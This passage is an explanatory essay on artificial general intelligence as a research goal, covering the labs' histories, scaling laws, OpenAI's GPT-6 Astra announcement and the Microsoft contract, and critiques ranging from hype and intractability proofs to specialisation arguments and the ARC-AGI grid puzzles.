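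His hesitation is understandable, given the term's reputation. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel recalls that during the AI winter, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was likely to be taken for "a nutcase". Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and later merged it with its other main AI laboratory. The merged lab, Google DeepMind, still says AI will "ultimately" lead to AGI.

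Brockman came to the goal by another route, which he describes in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. When he was learning to program, he read Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and was struck by its suggestion for how to pass the test. Since nobody could write down rules for answering every question, Turing proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. At Harvard, Brockman asked to do AI research, and his professors showed him language programs that relied on hand-coded grammar. He thought these programs would never scale to AGI. The successes of deep learning after 2012 changed his view of the field, and in 2015 he left the payments company Stripe and founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others.

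OpenAI's founding announcement that December used the phrase "human-level AI". The company formally defined its mission in terms of AGI in its 2018 charter. Brockman is telling the story more than a decade later and has an interest in making it neat, but the charter and Hassabis's talk date from well before either company had a system that anyone would have called general.

Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI began with language models. DeepMind first became known for a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. Brockman recalls that in November 2015 OpenAI's founders imagined an AI that would see a screen's pixels and operate a keyboard and mouse, with one network learning the whole task. Both ideas were closer to Sutton's programme than to a chatbot. OpenAI turned to language models after its researchers found that networks trained to predict text kept improving as they grew.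 Both companies therefore took up AI's original aim years before they adopted LLMs, and someone could accept this while doubting that LLMs will achieve that aim.

### Why predicting text might teach many skills

An LLM processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its training error, or loss, is the average of

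−ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39. If *p* is 0.5, it is 0.69, and a certain and correct prediction would have a loss of zero.

Predicting the next word well requires different abilities in different passages, even though the task looks narrow. Consider the sentence "The coach left at 9.40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at". Someone who knows only English grammar can predict that a time comes next, but predicting 10.15 requires addition. Predicting the next line of a computer program requires some grasp of what the program does, and predicting the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story requires following the clues. Nobody has to label these passages as exercises in arithmetic, programming or inference. A network also has too few weights to memorise everything it reads,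 so learning a method of addition that works in thousands of passages uses those weights better than storing thousands of separate answers.

A large gain in a useful skill can appear as a tiny improvement in average loss, which helps to explain why companies pay so much for tiny improvements. If one token in a thousand depends on addition, and training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by ln 9 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002. But for the same reason, a model can have a very low average loss while lacking a skill that its training text rarely requires.

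### What the scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss *L* falls as a power of the computing used in training, *C*:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^α

Here *C*₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05 if the developer chooses a sensible model size for the computing available. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much computing. These improvements are small for the computing required, but they were steady across a very wide range of sizes, so a company could train small models, draw the curve, and estimate how well a huge one would predict text before paying for it.

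Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effect of the model's size from that of its data. With *N* as the number of parameters and *D* as the number of training tokens, they estimated

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because some text is unpredictable. The other two are the added loss from limited model size and limited data. The formula implied that Gopher, a model DeepMind had already trained, was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann's team tested this by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text with about the same amount of computing.

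| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher but was trained on more data, and it did better on most tests. Scaling therefore means adding data as well as weights. Silver and Sutton warn that good human text will soon run out, which would be a problem for the laboratories because their own formula for scaling requires more data.

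The scaling laws predict average loss, not general intelligence. They don't predict which skills a model will acquire at a given loss, or whether some skills will need a different kind of training. The laboratories rely on experience to connect loss to general ability, since models with lower loss have so far been better at most things people have tried with them. That is a good reason to expect the next model to be better, but a weaker reason to expect that nothing essential is missing.

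### From predicting text to acting

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text that a user supplies, without any change to its weights. It got 34 per cent of three-digit additions right when given only the question, and 80 per cent when given several worked examples first. A plausible explanation is that GPT-3 learned to predict text containing many lists, tables and exercises, and the best way to continue them is to work out the pattern and apply it. This was a large change from narrow AI, because a new task no longer needed its own dataset and training.

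Developers then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the part of LLM training that Silver and Sutton welcomed. They also gave models tools. The model writes a request, for instance to run a program or open a web page, and the software around it carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there and can work through a long task as an agent by repeating this loop.

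OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can also operate ordinary software through the screen. Brockman calls this "almost" a universal connector, because agents previously needed a purpose-built link to each program, and much software offers no way to build one. This ability is close to what he says the founders imagined in 2015. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Companies choose their own demonstrations, and Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra would handle such work without critical errors.

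Stratechery's interviewer raised much the same objection with Brockman as Sutton does, that an LLM has learned but does not keep learning. Brockman answered that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad where the model writes notes is a detail. He thinks the system's ability to learn from its user and adapt is what counts, and he finds it amazing how far simple note-taking has gone. That is a sensible standard for a user, but it does not address skills that a written note cannot convey, such as Javed's example of relearning to walk.

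Another of Brockman's remarks supports Sutton's view better. He said that during 2026 OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions showing its models the right way to do various jobs. Some of these instructions now make Astra's work worse, because it finds better methods than the ones the staff wrote down. "The Bitter Lesson" describes this outcome for hand-built knowledge, though Sutton did not expect LLMs to provide evidence for it.

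### Is language "AGI-complete"?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues for the importance of text by suggesting that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it would give a machine a much broader capacity. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class.

As Musser explains the argument, Agüera y Arcas accepts that an LLM, like a chess engine, trains on one task, but he argues that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. Once a model has that knowledge, people can ask it for anything they can put into words, and it can call on other software where it is weak. He also separates generality from skill. The first LLMs were general though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic.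 On this view AGI came with the first LLMs, and he and the AI researcher Peter Norvig announced its arrival in a 2023 essay.

The human brain seems to be a counterexample to the idea that language holds other mental abilities together. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs are different because they don't cleanly separate language from reasoning. He may well be right, but his claim then applies to how these particular networks develop, not to every mind.

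The comparison with computer science is also loose. Computer scientists prove that a problem is complete by showing how to translate every other problem into it. Nobody has done that for language, and some problems look hard to translate. A person can describe in a sentence how to pick up a cup, but V-JEPA 2's robot arm needed a model of what its movements would do. Agüera y Arcas does establish that the range of requests is open-ended. That fits Wang's meaning of "general" (a system can *try* every problem it can represent) much better than the popular meaning (a system can solve whatever humans can).

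Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He expects it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency. Bach and Agüera y Arcas need not disagree about any fact, because the "AGI-complete" argument does not depend on how much text the model was trained on. Goertzel criticises the results. He has used Astra and says that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

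Even people within the laboratories disagree about what an AGI would be. Brockman wants "one AGI, one system, one unified stack". A week after Musser's article, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) proposed that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any one model. The essay's summary treats AGI as still to come, although Agüera y Arcas had just dated it to the first LLMs. The essay evidently uses the term in a more demanding sense, since a society of agents is supposed to exceed the single models that he already counts as general.

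### AGI as a term in a contract

For several years, the meaning of AGI mattered a great deal to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft put $1 billion into the company in 2019 and received rights to its "pre-AGI" technology, but not to AGI itself. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This arrangement was meant to keep the most powerful technology under the control of a non-profit with a public mission, but it also let OpenAI end Microsoft's access by applying a word that nobody had defined precisely. The $100 billion profit threshold in the leaked documents at least gave the two companies something they could measure.

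In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement. OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The revision also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, so less depended on the declaration.

By September 2026 a further revision had removed the trigger. Asked that month whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman told journalists that the term no longer had a contractual role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman could therefore talk about AGI's arrival without affecting Microsoft or having to satisfy a panel. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

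### The move to superintelligence and automated research

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning its aim to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. A few months later Meta named its new AI division Superintelligence Labs. In August Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people define it in several ways and some of those definitions depend on the nature of work, which keeps changing.

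This is less of a departure from the AGI community than it may seem. Goertzel and other pioneers always expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". That expectation has blurred the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas finds that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Someone who means superintelligence will deny that an AI is general because it is not superhuman, which confuses how many things a system can do with how well it does them.

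The laboratories have also adopted the more specific goal of automating AI research. In October 2025 Altman gave dates of September 2026 for an AI able to work as a research intern and March 2028 for a full automated researcher. The goal is as old as the field, since self-improvement was one of the seven problems in the Dartmouth proposal. It has an advantage over AGI because a company can check whether its research is going faster.

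OpenAI has reported some steps in this direction. Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models. Brockman also describes how the company used one of its models to help design a chip called Jalapeño. A month before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep finding improvements instead of stopping to study the ones it had already made. The model saved a lot of labour, but when the engineers read the results afterwards, they recognised many of the changes from their own list of things they would never have had time to do.

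Even if AI wrote most of a laboratory's code, its research might not go much faster. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 64 per cent as long as before, because the other work has not changed. If researchers spend much of the remaining time waiting for experiments on a limited number of chips, even perfect coding would do little to shorten it.

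### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, Brockman acknowledged that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". He said of its arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In the Stratechery interview, before the launch, he said the model might be the previous one, Astra or the next, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

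That last phrase makes AGI depend on what most people would accept, without any indication of what they do accept. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set the announcement beside the definition in OpenAI's charter. Brockman said it is "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era has begun, which is a much weaker claim than that Astra already outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

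Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared more bluntly that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and another 400,000 were on the way. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents. If AGI had already arrived then, Astra cannot have brought it, unless Huang had since changed his standard. The AGI Society noted that neither he nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

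On 16 September Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, directed by Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company that aims to make academic work accessible to the public. The institute states on its website that its essays are not Google's official view.

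The DeepMind Institute's directors defined AGI in their opening essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). They conceded that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but said "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI.

| Speaker | Exact words | Left undefined |
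|---|---|---|
| Brockman | "Welcome to the AGI era" | What AGI is, and which model reached it |
| Huang | "AGI has arrived" | What AGI is, and why it arrived twice in a year |
| Legg, Hassabis and Manyika | "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" | Which capabilities count, how good they must be, and when "soon" is |

The institute's definition is the most useful of these because it makes claims of AGI testable. A single basic task that people can do and the machine cannot would be evidence against such a claim. Legg has also been more precise about dates. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a Google DeepMind podcast from the previous December, he gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade. He described current systems as superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, continual learning and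 visual understanding. Sutton has built his research programme around continual learning, and LeCun has built much of his around visual understanding.

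## The case against AGI as a goal

While the laboratories announce that AGI is here or nearly here, other researchers think nobody should be aiming for it. Such objections are older than LLMs. Wang lists eight that he and Goertzel answered in 2007:

- AGI is impossible
- there is no such thing as general intelligence
- special-purpose systems work better
- current AI already includes AGI
- it is too early to work on AGI
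- AGI is nothing but hype
- research on AGI is not fruitful
- AGI is dangerous

Wang thinks some doubts about AGI come from misconceptions about what researchers are attempting, such as the idea that an AGI must be able to solve every problem. His response to the concern that AGI is dangerous is weaker. He accepts that many crucial safety problems are unsolved and concludes that AGI research should speed up to solve them, but faster research may also produce dangerous systems sooner.

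Several of the eight objections have since returned in more detailed forms, one of them with a mathematical proof.

### Six traps for researchers

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the goal is bad for science. They describe six traps, which are existing problems in AI research that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

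In the *illusion of consensus*, people use the same word for different goals and assume they agree. Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived is a later example, because each listener could supply a different definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the harm in hiding disagreement, not in disagreement itself. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and arguing about it openly brings out conflicts of values.

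*Supercharging bad science* happens when vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute. One research group built a model that could link particular objects with their wider visual context and described this as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that it has much to do with human imagination. Researchers also often explore what a system can do and then present the results as if they had tested a prediction. A vague goal makes this easier, since almost any result can count as a step towards AGI.

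*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about values as purely technical. The example given is universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure. The criticism is fair, because the measure's rankings depend heavily on the choice of reference machine.

A *goal lottery* occurs when people adopt a goal because of luck or money, even though it has little scientific or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's definition of AGI as an example, because it reduces many different considerations to economic value. They also cite the decades when most researchers neglected neural networks while companies invested in expert systems. Neural networks recovered in the 2010s partly because parallel-processing hardware, which suited them, had become widely available.

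Developers incur *generality debt* when they rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. The name comes from technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of input data and performance that surprises people. Most papers that depend on the idea never specify which meaning applies.

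*Normalised exclusion* means leaving people out of decisions about what AI is for. For example, companies say their systems will replace experts in many professions, and the media often repeat this without asking the experts. The cost of computing also excludes people, because even top research universities have only a fraction of the computing power large companies can use.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and give more people a say in choosing them. They consider the reply that the field could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They grant that the *Levels of AGI* proposal partly does this by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But they think people often adopt AGI because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also doubt that careful definitions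 can remove the term's utopian and dystopian associations.

The traps are real, but most also affect researchers who have no interest in AGI. Chasing benchmark scores, for example, results naturally from judging systems on fixed datasets, as narrow machine learning did. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples to support their claim that AGI aggravates these problems, but they do not compare AGI research with other AI research. Their argument for many goals is a good reason not to devote most of the world's computing power to one. It is also a reason to tolerate some work on general intelligence, as it would have been in 2006, when forty people attended the workshop in Bethesda.

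### Power, ideology and hype

Other critics ask who benefits from such a vague goal. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) say the term helps technology executives attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said people shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 but the Senate later rejected.

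In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from overlapping movements such as transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They think these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They also made an engineering argument, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but those are hard to define for a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment".

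Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how promises of AGI attract capital. Ordinary hype is usually short-lived because disappointment often follows. In deep hype, the promise is to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check it now. Its vagueness also makes failure easier to survive. A company that promises a better insulin is in trouble if it doesn't work, but one that promises AGI can change the product, the definition or the date.

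Such promises suit venture capitalists, who fund companies that have no immediate profits but might grow enormously. Metaphors, scenarios and prototypes help them picture a technology that doesn't exist yet. Belsunces Gonçalves calls these "sociotechnical fictions", because people accept them as part of science and technology without recognising them as fiction. The hype and the fictions reinforce each other and keep the investment coming.

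These critiques make claims about motives and claims about the technology, which need different evidence. Contracts, internal documents and lobbying records can help show whether executives use AGI to raise money or resist regulation, but only tests can show what a model can do. Hanna and Bender mix the two kinds of claim when they describe a chatbot as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words from other words. That describes how developers begin its training but doesn't settle whether the trained model can write a working program or navigate an unfamiliar game. Similarly, Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI is not technically feasible, but he relies on statements and documents from AGI's leaders, which can show what they promised but not whether it is feasible.

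An executive may exaggerate to attract investors and still have a product that works. The claims about motives are also much more convincing for a company whose contract reportedly defined AGI by its profits than for Wang and Goertzel, who worked on AGI for years with little money, or for the Dartmouth proposal, which listed no industrial applications.

The engineering argument is better, because it would apply even if everyone's motives were pure. The best reply is that people can test a general system separately for each important use, as they do with general-purpose computers. But someone has to decide which uses are important, and the system may still do harm in a use that nobody tested.

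Another reply is political. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who thinks the left has "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam's employer has an interest in how that discussion goes. But critics who fear that AI will concentrate power weaken their own case by assuming the technology doesn't work, because they have more reason to worry if it does.

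### A proof that AGI is out of reach

Whether AGI is a good goal would hardly matter if it were impossible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered a mathematical proof intended to show that it is. They accept that the human mind may be a kind of computation, but claim that learning to imitate it from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. For example, when *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*^3 steps needs a million, but one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30.

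They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A string of *n* bits describes each situation *s*. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ is human-like in that situation. Dr Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

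Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If 2 out of 8 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*^2, the program needs to succeed only 25.01 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time. The standard is so low that it would be remarkable if no practical method could meet it.

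The proof works by contradiction:

1. It starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples, each consisting of a string of bits *x* and a single bit *y*. Either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions.
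2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own problem.
3. The solver could run her method on the puzzle's examples, treating *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour.
4. The solver could then test the resulting program on new examples. If a perfect program exists, her method should find one that beats chance. If not, it can't.
5. After enough repetitions, the solver would almost certainly know the answer to the puzzle. Since the puzzle is intractable, Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method.

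Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will behave differently from people in a vast number of situations. They think dividing the task into parts wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly learn each part and join them together, they would have a quick way to learn the whole.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the mistake in the third step. Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, while the puzzle's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns what people do might fail completely on the puzzle, so such a method could exist without contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists already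 knew.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines can't learn to label those photographs, which they have done for years. It would even show that they can't learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a medium grey.

Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. A person's next move in chess, for example, will almost always be legal. Sources known to be unlearnable are very different. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result.

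A defender of the proof could point out that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including a hash function, so some human behaviour is unlearnable too. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such calculations. Learning becomes easier if the data include the intermediate steps, and the task is no longer a natural one if the data omit them. A complete dataset might also contain the program for the algorithm.

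Guerzhoy's objection defeats the theorem as an argument about AGI. It doesn't show that machine learning will produce AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Anyone trying to repair the proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to show that no learning method has built-in assumptions that suit that behaviour.

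Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from the existence of people. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language, so either producing them was tractable or something fantastically unlikely happened. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of producing human-level intelligence is intractable. It gives less reason to expect that someone could train a model to that level on a fixed budget, because evolution had billions of years and a planet to work with.

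In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a different argument that AGI is impossible. They say that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They add that people live in open-ended, non-ergodic environments, so even a very long record of the past may not be representative of the future. But people act intelligently in these environments without an exact model of them, and an AGI would only have to do as well as people. It also wouldn't have to work the way the brain does if another mechanism could do the same job. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need to show that every adequate mechanism is impossible to build, which is much harder than showing that the brain is too complex to model.

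### Superhuman specialists

The objection that general intelligence does not exist now has a famous supporter in LeCun. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that people are specialised animals who can't see their own limits. They are good at walking and recognising objects because their ancestors' survival depended on it, but they are poor at chess. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, would lose to a program that is not particularly difficult to write, and he seems good only compared with other people.

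Demis Hassabis, supported by Elon Musk, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough. A simple calculation supports them. A rule that turns 30 yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer corresponds to a table with about a billion rows, and nearly all such rules have no description much shorter than the table, so no person could learn them.

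Such a rule would be of little use to anyone, though. Most AGI researchers want a machine that can handle the kinds of problem that occur in the real world, and a person's inability to memorise a random table is not evidence against that goal.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than another on average over all possible problems. Suppose that a program has seen part of a table like the one above and has to predict the next answer. If every way of completing the table is equally likely, the program will be right half the time, whatever method it uses. To do better, it needs assumptions that are right for some problems and wrong for others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that systems with limited resources should specialise. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think a system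 that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting them.

The No Free Lunch theorem has much the same limitation as the proof about Dr Ingenia, because it covers every possible problem, including those with no pattern. Real problems often share structure, so practice at one helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Only experiments can show which happens in a particular case. In language, the results have largely favoured generality, as single LLMs have replaced separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions.

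In 2007, Wang and Goertzel answered the argument for specialised systems. They agreed that a solution designed for one problem usually works better on that problem than a general one, but they wanted general systems for problems that nobody has foreseen. This is still the best answer, because even a large collection of specialised systems needs something to deal with a new problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not really disagree with it. They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at anything people do and can learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure SAI by how fast it learns new skills, since a checklist of skills would never be complete. They think this goal favours world models and learning from unlabelled data, which is LeCun's own programme, though they don't insist on any one design.

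Measuring how fast a system learns is a sensible way to avoid rewarding preparation. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, and it is also close to Wang and Goertzel's definition of AGI, which concerns what a system can learn. But Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, so someone still has to choose the tasks, as with the definitions they reject. Learning to beat people at everything people do is also a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether one system should do all this or many specialised parts should share the work.

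### Whether it is too early

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts AGI as a possible destination but thinks researchers should pursue a nearer goal. He lists seven problems that an AGI would have to solve, including learning from little data, learning continually, knowing the limits of its own knowledge and working out what people mean by vague instructions. He argues that most of them are failures to adapt without human help. Researchers who aim directly at AGI must therefore either solve these problems along the way, in which case they might as well work on them openly, or hope that larger models will make solving them unnecessary.

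Kriuk would measure progress by how many settings a person has to adjust for each new task, such as the learning rate or the design of the network. His adaptivity index is

α = (1 − *h* ÷ *h*ₘₐₓ) × ρ

where *h* is the number of settings the system needs, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number that a hand-tuned specialist needs, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and an adaptive system needs 5 and performs 95 per cent as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

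This gives researchers something to improve every year, which Hayes-Roth thought a field needed. But the index gives a choice that hardly matters the same weight as one that decides whether the system works, and Kriuk admits that developers could game it by hiding their choices inside the system. He also counts choosing a prompt as tuning, although part of any prompt just specifies what the user wants, and even a perfectly adaptive assistant would need that information.

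Working on the intermediate problems first is reasonable, and Sutton's programme already does this for continual learning. But direct work on AGI is premature only if these problems can be solved separately and the solutions combined later. Newell's argument against studying the mind piece by piece is a reason to doubt that they can. Nobody knows which view is right, so there is good reason for some researchers to work on the parts and others on complete systems.

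### A milestone that changes little

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, that reaching AGI would not cause a sudden change. Their argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible or badly defined. If AGI were such a momentous event, they write, it should be obvious when someone has built it. They think a company's declaration that it has done so is "not an actionable event" for businesses, governments or anyone concerned with safety. Even if everyone agreed that a system had crossed some threshold of ability, other industries would need many further innovations before they could make full use of it. This fits their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which, as Goldfeder and colleagues summarise it, forecasts major effects from AI but rejects extreme predictions.

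Narayanan gives a reason for the delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk. An AI system that books travel, for example, has to handle many unusual cases. It can learn to do this, but Narayanan thinks it will often have to learn by working on real tasks inside real organisations, which limits the speed of progress. Cotra asks what would happen if better models could transfer what they learn in areas where data are easy to collect to areas where data are hard to collect. Much of the slow learning on the job would then be unnecessary. The disagreement therefore depends on how well skills transfer, which is also what separates a general system from a narrow one.

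The claim that declaring AGI would have no consequences for business had at least one exception at the time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but that exception has since gone. It is harder to accept that a declaration would have no consequences for safety. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research immediately, and a criminal can use one to break into computers, without waiting for hospitals, law firms or any other industry to adapt. But such dangers might come from particular abilities well before a system meets any definition of AGI, so governments would still do better to watch for those abilities than to wait for an announcement.

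## Are today's large models general?

Whether a model counts as AGI matters to the research camps because much of their disagreement is about what current models lack, though governments may be able to ignore the question. One view is that frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra already have general intelligence. The other is that they have a very wide set of trained skills, which resembles general intelligence because their training covered almost everything people ask them to do. Both views predict good results on familiar tasks. On tasks unlike anything in the training data, a model with only trained skills should fail, while a general learner should do badly at first and then improve quickly.

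New tasks are therefore the best evidence, and the ARC-AGI tests are a long-running attempt to supply them. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 with his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

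### Puzzles on coloured grids

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the format of the puzzles in the first two versions. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then applies the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. A pair from a simple puzzle might look like this, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

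```
. . . . . .          . . . . . .
. . G . . .          . . G . . .
. G . G . .    →     . G Y G . .
. . G . G .          . . G Y G .
. . . G . .          . . . G . .
. . . . . .          . . . . . .
```

The rule is that black cells turn yellow if green cells enclose them. This pair also fits other rules, such as drawing a short yellow diagonal in the middle of the grid. Another pair might exclude that rule by including a green outline with a gap, whose inside stays black. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Each has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles doesn't help with new ones.

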